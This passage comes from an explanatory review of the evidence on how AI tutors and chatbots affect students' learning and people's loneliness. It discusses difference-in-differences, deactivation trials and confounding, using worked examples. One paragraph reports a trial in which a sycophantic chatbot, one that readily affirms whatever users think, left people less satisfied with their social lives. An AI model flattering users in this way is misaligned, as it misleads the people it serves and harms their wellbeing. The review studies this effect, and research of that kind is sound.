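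Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, and the university had found each of them a partner. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. For a housebound widow whom nobody would otherwise have texted, the journal group may be closer to the right comparison than the students with a partner. (It would still be worth asking whether someone could find her a partner.)

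### Who would have had a tutor?

A human tutor is a fair baseline only for someone who would have had one. Suppose that over a year a human tutor raises scores by 0.30 SD compared with no help, and an AI tutor raises them by 0.15 SD. A girl whose parents replace her human tutor with the AI ends up 0.15 SD below where she would have been, while a boy who uses the AI and would otherwise have had no help ends up 0.15 SD above.

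Now suppose that a school gives the AI to everybody and stops all human tutoring. If p is the share of pupils who would otherwise have had a tutor, the average effect is:

0.15 − 0.30 × p

The school could instead keep its tutors and give the AI only to the pupils who have no tutor. Then the average effect is 0.15 × (1 − p).

| Pupils who would have had a tutor | AI replaces the tutors | AI only for pupils without a tutor |
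|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.15 SD | +0.15 SD |
| 20% | +0.09 SD | +0.12 SD |
| 40% | +0.03 SD | +0.09 SD |
| 60% | −0.03 SD | +0.06 SD |
| 80% | −0.09 SD | +0.03 SD |
| 100% | −0.15 SD | 0 |

Replacing the tutors with the AI leaves the school's average unchanged if half of the pupils would otherwise have had a tutor, because those pupils lose 0.15 SD and the rest gain 0.15 SD. If only 20% would have had one, the school could truthfully report that the AI had raised its average, even though those pupils were worse off. They may well be the ones who needed help most, since schools often reserve tutoring for pupils who have fallen behind.

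In most American schools the share is probably well below half. Kraft and colleagues cite a national survey from December 2022 in which 37% of public schools said they offered intensive tutoring, defined as at least three half-hour sessions a week. Only a fifth of those schools strongly agreed that they could effectively provide it to every pupil who needed it. The share also varies by family. In a suburb where most parents would pay for a tutor, the human baseline is fair for most children. The same AI could lower the average there and raise it in a poorer district.

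Tutoring would probably add less than 0.30 SD if it were expanded to every child. This lowers the standard for the AI even if we compare it with universal tutoring, which is a reasonable goal, rather than with what the school now provides. In the largest programmes that Kraft and colleagues studied, which served thousands of pupils, tutors added 0.16 SD. That is almost the same as the AI's 0.15 SD, though the AI's effect might shrink too if most pupils never open it. Money also limits the choice. At about $4,000 a pupil, roughly what Saga costs, $100,000 buys tutoring for 25 children. In a school of 1,000, that raises the average by less than 0.01 SD, even if each of the 25 gains the full 0.30.

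The AI can change who would otherwise have had a tutor. Suppose that every pupil in a school has a human tutor until the school buys the AI and lets the tutors go. A year later, the head teacher considers cancelling the AI. If the school cancelled it, the pupils would have neither the AI nor a tutor, so the AI seems to be worth 0.15 SD to each of them. But each pupil is 0.15 SD worse off than if the school had never bought it.

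## Do effects on learning add up over months and years?

A small monthly effect can add up to a large one, but only if enough of it lasts. Suppose that using a chatbot lowers a student's unaided skill by 0.05 SD every month. If none of the loss fades, it reaches 1.2 SD after 24 months, which would take an average student down to about the 12th percentile. If 80% of the accumulated loss carries over from each month to the next, it levels off near 0.25 SD, because by then the student recovers 0.05 SD a month, which offsets the new loss.

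If r is the share that carries over, the rule is:

loss this month = r × loss last month + 0.05

When r is below 1, the loss approaches 0.05 / (1 − r). But r can also be above 1, because a gap can widen by itself. A student who never learned fractions will get less out of lessons on algebra. The last column of the table assumes that the existing loss grows by 5% a month:

| Months of use | 80% carries over | 100% carries over | 105% carries over |
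|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 6 | 0.18 SD | 0.30 SD | 0.34 SD |
| 12 | 0.23 SD | 0.60 SD | 0.80 SD |
| 24 | 0.25 SD | 1.20 SD | 2.23 SD |

A one-month trial could not distinguish these cases. They also differ after the student stops using the chatbot. Six months later, only about a quarter of the loss remains if 80% carries over each month, but all of it remains if 100% does.

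### Fade-out and skills that build on skills

Kraft found that the effect of an education programme usually shrinks after the programme ends, which researchers call fade-out. Pupils may forget what they gained, or the comparison group may catch up because next year's teacher covers the same topics with everyone. A loss caused by AI could also fade, because the AI users catch up or because their classmates forget what they learned. Fading can take a while, since Contractor and Reyes still found gains after a week and Barcaui still found losses after 45 days.

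Economists use the term "dynamic complementarity" to mean that having some skills makes it easier to acquire others. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, take the idea from James Heckman and Chase Corbin. They suggest that students who hand their homework to an AI may remember less of the current topic and absorb less of the next one. They also cite research on "cognitive endurance", the ability to sustain effortful attention. If homework trains that ability, a student who hands over homework in one subject could fall behind even in subjects where they never use AI.

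Fade-out and complementarity can occur together, and it takes long observation to see which is stronger. Most randomised trials of AI have lasted from a few minutes to a semester. Strömberg and colleagues instead used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese students who chose for themselves whether to use AI.

### A comparison built from four numbers

Since nobody assigned these students to use AI, the researchers needed another way to estimate how the users would have done without it. They chose difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed group. Take an invented school where some students start using AI in February and the others never do:

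| Average exam score | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using AI in February | 72 | 66 | −6 |
| Never used AI | 70 | 73 | +3 |

The users' scores fell by 6 points while the comparison group's rose by 3, so the estimated effect is −6 − 3 = −9 points. The users' counterfactual baseline in June is 72 + 3 = 75, and they scored 66. Comparing only the two groups' June scores would give −7 instead of −9, because that comparison leaves out the users' two-point head start.

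The estimate is right only if the users would also have gained 3 points without AI. This parallel trends assumption allows the two groups to start at different levels, as they do here, but not to follow different trends. Nobody can test it directly, because we can't observe how the users would have scored without AI, but researchers can check whether the two groups' scores changed at the same rate before February. If the users had already been losing 2 points a month in the autumn, the estimate would count a decline that began without AI as an effect of AI. Even if the trends matched perfectly in the autumn, something else could have affected the users in February.

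The Chinese students started in different months, which researchers call staggered adoption. Strömberg and colleagues used a method by the econometricians Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna that repeats the four-number comparison for each starting month g and each later month t:

effect(g, t) = average change from month g − 1 to month t among students who started in month g, minus the average change over the same months among students who never started

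They then averaged the results by the number of months since students had started. An older approach fits one regression to all students, which partly compares late starters with early starters. If the early starters' scores are still falling, the late starters' losses look smaller than they are. On the Chinese data, the estimated average loss in exam scores over all months of use was 10.4% with the older approach and 13.5% with the newer one.

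### Thirty months in one Chinese county

The students were in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China with more than a million people and a GDP per person of just under $6,000. In June 2025, the local education bureau asked them when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had used it by then, up from almost none in 2022. The bureau also supplied their scores on monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework, and the time between opening and submitting each assignment.

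The comparison group is the fifth of students who said they had never used AI. They closely resembled the users in family background and early exam scores, and the two groups' scores moved almost exactly in parallel until the users started. The effects below are percentages of the average score among students who were not using AI:

| Outcome | Length of AI use | Effect | Effect in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
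| Homework score | 6 to 10 months | +18% | +1.9 |
| Monthly exams | 6 to 10 months | −20% | −1.4 |
| Each entrance exam, all users | Any | about −7% | about −0.45 |
| High-school entrance exam | 2 years or more | −24% | −1.5 |
| College entrance exam | 2 years or more | −18% | −1.3 |

Users also spent about 30% less time on each assignment, down from 64 minutes to 45. Their homework therefore looked better even though they were learning less.

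A loss of 1.4 SD would take an average student to about the 8th percentile. This SD is for scores averaged across seven to nine subjects, which vary less between students than scores in a single subject, so a loss of the same size is fewer SDs within one subject. In maths, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD. The losses in other subjects were also roughly half of 1.4 SD, which is still very large.

The loss in monthly exam scores was small in the first month, grew for about six months and then stayed roughly level. This looks like the case in which 80% carries over. However, monthly exams mostly cover recent lessons, so an old gap can stop affecting scores even if the student never fills it.

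### Why entrance-exam scores fell later

The entrance exams cover several years of lessons. A student who first used AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material for that summer's exam without it. Strömberg and colleagues think this is why the full loss took about two years to appear, and they conclude that short studies systematically underestimate the long-run harm from AI.

The longer a student uses AI, the more of the syllabus they may fail to learn, even if no gap makes the next one bigger. Suppose that an exam covers 36 months of lessons evenly and that a student loses 20% of the marks on everything taught after they start using AI. Six months of use would lower the score by about 3%, 24 months by 13%, and 33 months, the longest period the records allow, by 18%. The estimates of 18% and 24% are at or above the top of this range, so some compounding is possible, but the evidence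 for it is weak.

The two-year figures also come from a small group of students. To have used AI for two years by June 2025, a student had to start by June 2023, and few did. Students with high starting scores tended to adopt AI two or three months earlier than those with low scores, and also lost more (24% in monthly exams for the top third, against 16% for the bottom third). Some of the apparent growth in losses over time may therefore reflect who started early.

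The study attracted wide attention after The Economist charted its results in August, but popular accounts have tended to omit the two-year condition. For example, Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, wrote that overall performance on the high-school entrance exam had fallen by 24%. The average loss among all AI users was 7%, and the loss across all students was smaller still, because some never used AI.

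Another result is evidence against steady accumulation. Among students who had used AI for exactly five months, the loss in monthly exams was about 25% in early 2023 but 16% by June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues found a similar decline when they followed only those who reported starting in October 2022, so the changing mix of users can't explain it. They suggest that students or teachers were adapting. But these early users also gained a month of experience with each month that passed. Their losses may have shrunk because schools changed, because the tools changed or because people get better at learning with AI, and we can't tell which from this group.

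The results also don't show what happens when students stop using AI. The study counts students as users from the month they first try AI, so it compares them with how they would have done if they had never started. Finding out whether a child would recover after quitting requires comparing students who quit with similar students who carry on.

### Heavy users, and students who kept doing their homework

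Students who reported using AI for less than an hour a week lost about 5% in monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost about 30%. We would expect heavier users to lose more if AI were the cause. But students chose how much to use AI and reported their use only once, at the end of the study. Some of the heaviest users may have turned to AI more because they were falling behind.

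Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for a homework assignment. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished faster than that, and half finished in under 45 minutes. These faster students got high homework scores, about what the AI tools would have got on similar questions, but very low exam scores. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that they were outsourcing their homework to AI.

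Users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment scored about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. The users' homework scores were higher, which suggests that they were using AI for their homework. Their exam scores had been about average before they started using AI, so they weren't the strongest students.

This fits the trials in which losses appeared mainly when an AI did the practice for the learner. It does not show that making everyone spend an hour on homework would remove the loss. AI use itself changes homework time, and students who kept it up may have had stricter parents or known more about how to learn with AI. Strömberg and colleagues state that the link between homework time and exam scores isn't causal. The comparison also gives little reason to expect AI to raise exam scores, because even the AI users who kept up their homework time did no better than non-users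 who worked equally long.

### Could something else explain the fall?

The researchers depend on students' memories of when they started. Teachers told students to check the registration dates in their apps, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues reply that scores did not begin to fall before the reported start, as they would have if students had reported dates that were too late. Dates that were too early would make the loss seem to build up more slowly but would not change its eventual size.

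This reply works for random mistakes, but less well if a student whose marks fell in March now remembers March as the month when the AI use began. That error would produce a sharp fall at the reported date and no decline beforehand. The earliest dates are also suspicious. Some students reported starting in September or October 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November. These students may have misremembered or counted other software as generative AI. The decline in the penalty since early 2023 is especially uncertain because its first estimates come from them.

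Something else may also have lowered students' scores at about the time they started using AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to work elsewhere. Their children often do worse at school, and might also turn to a chatbot for help that a parent used to give. Strömberg and colleagues answer that such shocks should also hit students who don't use AI, but the average score fell by more than 20% over six months for only five of those students. This argument is most persuasive for 2022 and 2023, when nearly all students were still non-users, so any large shock would have shown up among them.

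Demombynes accepts that shocks can't explain the whole effect but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller than reported. That seems right, because a shock too small to cause a 20% fall could still cause part of it. Other methods can account for students changing their AI use month by month in response to falling marks. It is also a little surprising that scores were so stable without AI, since some teenagers in the county must have fallen ill or lost a parent.

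The size of the effect is harder to accept. Demombynes calls it "extraordinarily large" and contrasts it with a gain of 0.31 SD from AI tutoring in Nigeria. It looks even larger when compared with the spread of scores before AI. The SD of students' average scores was nearly 15 points over the whole study, partly because AI users' scores fell so far, but only 10 or 11 points in September 2022. A drop of 20 points is close to 2 SD when measured against that earlier spread.

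Strömberg and colleagues reply that averaging across subjects makes the effect look about twice as large in standard deviations as it would in one subject. They also argue that AI is an unusually powerful technology, so there is no reason to expect ordinary effect sizes. Finally, they note that their 20% loss is close to the 17% loss that Bastani and colleagues found in Turkey. In standard deviations, however, the Turkish loss was less than a quarter of the Chinese students' loss in maths.

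The time saved on homework doesn't obviously explain such a loss either. Users saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or about 5% to 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues point out that working through problems from memory teaches more per hour than most kinds of study, and may also help students follow the next lesson. They add that students who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource weekday tasks too. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not measure weekday tasks.

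For the entrance exams, the researchers can't check whether the two groups were on parallel paths, because each student takes each exam only once. Instead, they used the last monthly exam before a student started using AI. A separate regression that adjusted for earlier scores gave a similar average loss of 5% to 6%. In 2022, students who later used AI scored almost the same on the high-school entrance exam as those who didn't. The subjects with the largest losses in monthly exams also had the largest losses in entrance exams, and it is hard to think of another cause that would produce this pattern.

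These checks make it unlikely that the users were simply weaker students already. They don't rule out a later shock, and few students had two years of use. The average loss of 5% to 7% is therefore better supported than the losses of 18% and 24%.

*Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (Henkel, 2026) lists among its limitations that it relies on reported AI use, measures homework time indirectly, and lacks detail about the quality of the exams. The last limitation matters most for the monthly exams, which the students' own teachers wrote and marked. It is much less of a concern for the entrance exams, because provincial panels write them in a closed facility and two graders mark each answer without knowing whose it is.

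Spillovers could also have distorted the comparison, since teachers might set easier exams as more of the class fell behind, or AI users with free evenings might distract their friends from studying. But the scores of students who never used AI did not vary significantly with the share of users in their class. Easier exams in some classrooms can't explain the result, because the loss after six months was about 23% on exams that were the same for every school in the county.

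### What other records show

University grades support the first half of the Chinese result, that marks for unsupervised work go up. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) studied about 36,000 students in Israel, comparing each student's grades in courses marked mainly on take-home work with their grades in other courses, before and after ChatGPT appeared. AI raised the take-home grades by roughly 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100. This is far less than 18%, but it averages over everyone in those courses, including students who never used AI.

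*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer check on both halves, using data from ALEKS, an American maths platform. It compares word problems with graphing problems, as in FutureEd's example. This is also a difference-in-differences, but it compares types of problem rather than groups of students. It doesn't rely on anyone remembering when they started using AI.

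Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high-school students, relative to graphing problems. It fell by 9% in middle school and did not detectably change in grade 5, where children were presumably less free to use a chatbot. Students did not speed up on word problems in supervised placement tests, so they had not simply become faster at maths.

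Rismanchian and colleagues also looked at 6,698 answers from supervised tests, to questions the platform had chosen at random. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graphing problems, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%. For a question that 70% of students used to get right, a 25% fall in the odds means that about 64% now do. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. A worse curriculum or a weaker intake of students would be unlikely to lower scores in supervised tests while raising them in unsupervised ones.

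The effect is in the same direction as in the Chinese study, but much smaller. By a standard conversion, a 25% fall in the odds is about 0.16 SD. This figure averages over users and non-users, so the loss among users was probably larger. But even if only half the students relied on AI, it would be about 0.3 SD, compared with 0.84 in the Chinese study. The comparison would also miss any harm that AI did to learning about graphs. New students take the placement tests each quarter, so the growing gap may reflect AI use spreading from one intake to the next rather than a loss building up in the same person.

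## What do trials that assign or remove chatbots show about social life?

Most of these trials find little or no effect on loneliness over two to four weeks, and what they can show depends on what the comparison group was doing. The evidence comes mainly from questionnaires about loneliness, mood and time spent with other people. In most of the trials, researchers ask people to talk to a chatbot regularly. In a deactivation experiment, they instead ask randomly chosen existing users to give up the technology for a time.

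### When everyone has a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on social life in the 28-day ChatGPT trial from which Shi and colleagues took their figures on changing preferences. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each of the 981 participants a conversation topic and either text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, which made nine conditions.

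By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. Every participant used ChatGPT, so there were no non-users to compare them with, and ChatGPT may not have caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

Random assignment does allow a fair comparison between the nine conditions. The March 2025 version reported that people who spoke to ChatGPT ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed. But that comparison adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, and people with the expressive voice used it for about six minutes a day, against about four for those who typed. Someone who speaks to it for only four minutes a day may be less interested in it than a typical person who types for four minutes. Adjusting for time can therefore bring back the confounding that random assignment removed.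 The latest version reports no significant effects of the assigned condition.

Participants could talk for longer than the required five minutes a day, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. The heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable than lighter users with the same starting measurements. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, and those who became lonelier during the month for other reasons may have talked to ChatGPT more. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* quotes Fang asking whether loneliness increases use or the reverse.

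The trial also provides little evidence about people who dislike chatbots. According to Shi and colleagues, the researchers excluded 644 people who missed too many daily tasks and 101 who used the chatbot too little, so anyone who found the conversations dispiriting and stopped is missing from the results. About half of those who remained had already been using ChatGPT at least a few times a week, so for them the trial changed how they used it more than whether they used it.

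### Word games and other kinds of chatbot

A trial needs a comparison group that spends the same weeks without a chatbot, to separate the chatbot's effect from the season's. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. People with Replika reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

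Word games are a good comparison for finding out whether Replika differs from other ways of spending ten minutes alone with a screen. If both activities took the same amount of time away from friends, however, the trial would find no difference even though both did harm. It was also small. By the usual formula, a trial with the 155 people who finished has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 SD, so it could easily have missed one of 0.1 or 0.2. (The British Columbia trial reported by 404 Media, which used a daily written sentence as its comparison, also found no extra benefit from a chatbot.)

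Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues in which the comparison group kept using AI and the internet as usual. This baseline is closer to ordinary life than three weeks of word games, but it includes AI use. The participants who talked to a chatbot about emotional matters became more attached to it, but not dependent on it.

Fortune (2026) reports that in a month-long experiment by Louis Fréget and two colleagues, people who typed personal stories to a chatbot enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also ate alone more often and spent less time with friends and family. Fréget suspects that such conversations sometimes prolong rumination. Fortune calls the experiment one of the largest causal tests of its kind, so it may have found effects that the Replika trial was too small to detect.

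Other researchers compare one kind of chatbot with another. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. People who used the warm versions became more attached to them, but ended with about the same emotional and social health as people who used the cold versions (differences of 0.00 and 0.04 SD). This similarity doesn't rule out equal harm from both.

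Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British politics for a month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD. This could mean that the emotional conversations did harm or that the political ones did good. The researchers therefore compared both groups with another 1,506 people, who had a single conversation at the start of the month. The politics group had better emotional health than these people, by 0.09 SD, and the emotional topics group was no different from them. The apparent harm of emotional conversation therefore depends on the comparison group.

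The comparison with a single conversation is weaker evidence, because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a month or a single session. The paper may also contain a misprint, because it gives 0.08 to 0.25 as the plausible range for the 0.09 estimate, and such a range should be centred on the estimate.

For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to no chatbot or to one that was sycophantic (readily affirming whatever the user thinks), neutral or challenging. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 conversations over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD. Both groups spent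 about the same amount of time with other people, so the sycophantic chatbot seems to have affected how people felt about that time more than how much of it they spent.

Language models tend to agree with their users, so the researchers had to add a second step to the neutral chatbot that removed affirming language from each reply. Comparing against this chatbot isolates the effect of affirmation, but few people outside the trial use one like it. The researchers also chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep, so this effect may be smaller in everyday use.

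The group without a chatbot could have served as a no-AI baseline, but the main results compare the sycophantic chatbot with the other two. That group answered surveys only at the beginning and end, while the questions about social satisfaction were apparently in the surveys between those. The sycophantic chatbot may have lowered people's satisfaction, or it may have had no effect while the neutral one raised it.

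### Two weeks without AI

In these trials, people start a new routine that lasts a few weeks. Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, wanted to study people who already used chatbots regularly. She told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that AI assistants were already common when her team planned its experiment and that deactivation seemed well suited to studying sustained use. Economists had already used this method to study social media.

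*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for 14 days and 319 for one day. Few participants were looking for company from a chatbot. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations.

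The baseline here is two weeks of almost normal AI use. Zhao and colleagues gave the comparison group a one-day break partly to make the study's purpose harder for its members to guess. They also hoped the break would keep dropout rates similar in the two groups.

| Outcome | Effect of the two-week break | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | Yes |
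| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD | Yes |
| Number of social interactions each day | +0.15 SD | Yes |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 SD | No |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 SD | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 SD | Yes |

People saw more of each other and felt a little less lonely, but the break had no significant effect on their emotional state or broader well-being.

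A fall of 0.10 SD moves an average person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.30 SD or more. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than that suggests, but by the usual calculation the true fall could be from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The main analysis differed from the one they had registered in advance, but they report that the registered method, corrected for dropout, gave estimates of similar size.

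Zhao and colleagues suggest that giving up a writing and search tool could make people less lonely because the tool replaces small requests for help, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. When they asked people in the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned turning to a person instead of an AI. About 19% described seeking out more contact in general, and 9% mentioned free time or fewer distractions. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from spending less time on screens in general. Another 42% of the answers described little or no change. These figures have no comparison group, and some people would presumably have reported a better social life after two weeks in early summer even if they had kept using the tool.

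### Who stopped, and what they reported

Everyone in the experiment had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, of whom 2,895 were willing and 1,250 met all the conditions. A programmer who depends on an assistant for work, or a widower whose chatbot is his main company, would probably have wanted more money or refused. The average effect therefore applies to people who could do without AI fairly easily. Some may have joined because they already wanted a break from AI.

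The researchers enforced the break with a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Neither measure would have caught someone using Google's Gemini on a phone, so the researchers also asked people whether they had cheated. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who finished, 81% appeared to have complied fully. Cheating makes the two groups more alike, so if anything it probably made the effect look smaller.

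The one-day break did not keep dropout equal. In the comparison group, 26% left before the end, compared with 14% in the two-week group, whose members had an $80 bonus to lose instead of $5.71. If contented people in the comparison group were the most likely to leave, those who stayed would be lonelier than average, making two weeks without AI look better than it was. The bias would run the other way if lonely people were the most likely to leave. Zhao and colleagues corrected for missing answers, but their correction assumes that they knew enough about participants to predict those answers.

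Expectations are harder to account for. People know whether they have gone two weeks without AI, and after making the effort they may want to believe it did them good. Nobody reported feeling much happier, which is evidence against a general wish to please the researchers. But a person who expects less screen time to mean more company could still report less loneliness without reporting more happiness. The daily counts of social interactions are somewhat more reassuring, because conversations are easier to count than feelings are to rate, but they are also self-reported.

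Two weeks after the break ended, people in the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the comparison group, by 0.43 SD. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in time or messages. The records cover fewer people and vary a lot, so they don't prove the self-reports wrong, but they leave it unclear whether the lower loneliness at follow-up came from using less AI, from contacts made during the break, or from a lasting belief that the break had helped.

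The higher estimate at follow-up, 0.16 SD compared with 0.10 SD during the break, doesn't show that the benefit grew. Only 442 people answered the follow-up, including 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the comparison group. The two estimates also come from different calculations, and the plausible range for the later one is roughly 0.03 to 0.30 SD, which covers most of the range for the earlier one.

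### Why removing AI does not recreate a life without it

A person who gives up AI after three years is not the person who never started. Take an invented man, Karl, and three loneliness scores out of 100. A is his score if he keeps using AI, B is his score two weeks after stopping, and C is the score he would have now if he had never used it. The total effect of AI on his loneliness is:

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

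A deactivation experiment estimates the average of A − B. It provides no estimate of B − C, the part of AI's influence that remains after two weeks without it. The table shows how far apart the two answers can be. A positive effect means that AI made Karl lonelier:

| What happens | A: keeps using AI | B: two weeks after stopping | C: never used AI | Effect by removal (A − B) | Total effect (A − C) |
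|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He goes straight back to his old social life | 50 | 45 | 45 | +5 | +5 |
| His lost friendships don't return | 50 | 49 | 40 | +1 | +10 |
| Stopping upsets him | 50 | 54 | 45 | −4 | +5 |
| AI helped him make friends, and he keeps them | 50 | 50 | 56 | 0 | −6 |

Removal gives the right answer only in the top row. In the third row it gets the direction wrong, because Karl feels worse without AI although it has made him lonelier than he would have been if he had never used it. This is the same difference as between stepwise inaction and inaction from the start, and averaging over hundreds of people does not remove it.

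Some evidence suggests that habits formed with AI could outlast a short break. In two experiments by Shi and colleagues, people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Immediately afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. This preference may fade with time. But if five minutes can shift it that much, someone who has confided in a chatbot for three years may not start confiding in friends or family during a two-week break.

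Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that two weeks is too short. The gap between the groups in social interactions and time spent socialising widened during the break, and people in the two-week group reported a greater sense of competence and autonomy only at the follow-up. A longer break might have had larger effects, or the novelty might have worn off. People who know they will get their assistant back in two weeks can also postpone difficult tasks, so they have little reason to relearn a skill or find someone who can help regularly.

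How people react to losing access to AI seems to depend on what they use it for. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues found no worsening of mood, but their participants mostly used AI for practical tasks and had agreed to stop. If a deactivation experiment recruited people in love with a companion chatbot, its results would partly reflect their grief at losing it.

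Lost friendships and skills are the hardest effects to measure. If Karl stopped seeing his friends in the first year, they may have moved away or found other company, and two weeks without the chatbot won't bring them back. Removing it would then have almost no effect because the damage was permanent, and a reader could easily mistake that for evidence of no damage.

In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer had larger falls in loneliness during the break, while the time they usually spent on AI each day made no difference. We would expect this if AI's influence is cumulative, gradually taking over more of the occasions on which people used to turn to each other. But the researchers randomised the length of the break, not when people opened their accounts, so early adopters may simply have had more friends to go back to.

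## How can cause be separated from choice when use and mood affect each other?

Nobody is likely to randomise three years of chatbot use, so most evidence about its long-term effects on mood has to come from people who choose when to use it. Their choices depend partly on how they feel. Someone who is lonely in March may install a companion app in April, and the app may then change how lonely they are in May. The Stanford HAI article *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few friends use AI companions heavily, see even less of other people and become lonelier. But the evidence behind it is a correlation, which would also appear if lonely people turned to chatbots and the chatbots had no effect on them. The same doubt applies to the finding that heavier users in the MIT and OpenAI trial ended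 the month lonelier.

With two months of use, the possible effects run like this:

- use in month 1 → loneliness after month 1
- loneliness after month 1 → use in month 2
- loneliness after month 1 → loneliness after month 2
- use in month 2 → loneliness after month 2

To estimate the combined effect of both months of use, a researcher has to decide whether to adjust for loneliness after month 1. Without adjustment, lonely people's tendency to use chatbots will look like harm from chatbots. But adjusting, by comparing only people who were equally lonely after month 1, removes any effect the first month of use had through loneliness. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernán and Brumback, 2000) shows that standard regression can be biased in this situation whether or not it adjusts for the intermediate variable. Difference-in-differences doesn't solve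 the problem either if people start using a chatbot just as their mood is changing.

Adjusting for mood can also create bias. Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot for a month and 1,000 similar people don't. In each group, 200 people have just been through a break-up, which makes them lonely, and the chatbot makes another 200 of its users lonely. Among only the lonely people, all 200 non-users have had a break-up, but only half of the 400 users have. If a break-up adds 10 points to someone's loneliness score the following month, the lonely users will score 5 points lower on average than the lonely non-users. This comparison makes the chatbot seem protective, although its only effect was to make 200 people lonely.

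### Two months of chatbot use

In an invented example, 2,000 people start out equally lonely. A coin toss decides who uses a companion chatbot in month 1, and in month 2 everyone chooses for themselves. After month 1, 600 of the 1,000 users are lonely, compared with 400 of the 1,000 non-users. Each person's final loneliness score is 40, plus 20 if they were lonely after month 1, plus 2 if they used the chatbot in month 2.

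| Month 1 | After month 1 | Month 2 | People | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Lonely | Chatbot | 480 | 62 |
| Chatbot | Lonely | No chatbot | 120 | 60 |
| Chatbot | Not lonely | Chatbot | 120 | 42 |
| Chatbot | Not lonely | No chatbot | 280 | 40 |
| No chatbot | Lonely | Chatbot | 280 | 62 |
| No chatbot | Lonely | No chatbot | 120 | 60 |
| No chatbot | Not lonely | Chatbot | 120 | 42 |
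| No chatbot | Not lonely | No chatbot | 480 | 40 |

We made up the rules, so we know the true effect. If everyone used the chatbot in both months, 60% would be lonely after month 1 and the average final score would be 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 42 = 54. If nobody used it, 40% would be lonely after month 1 and the average would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48. Two months of use therefore add 6 points. Four come from the extra loneliness after month 1 and two from use in month 2.

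A researcher who has only the table could get two other answers:

| Comparison | Chatbot in both months | Chatbot in neither | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 54 | 48 | 6 |
| Crude | 58 | 44 | 14 |
| Adjusted for loneliness after month 1 | 52 | 50 | 2 |

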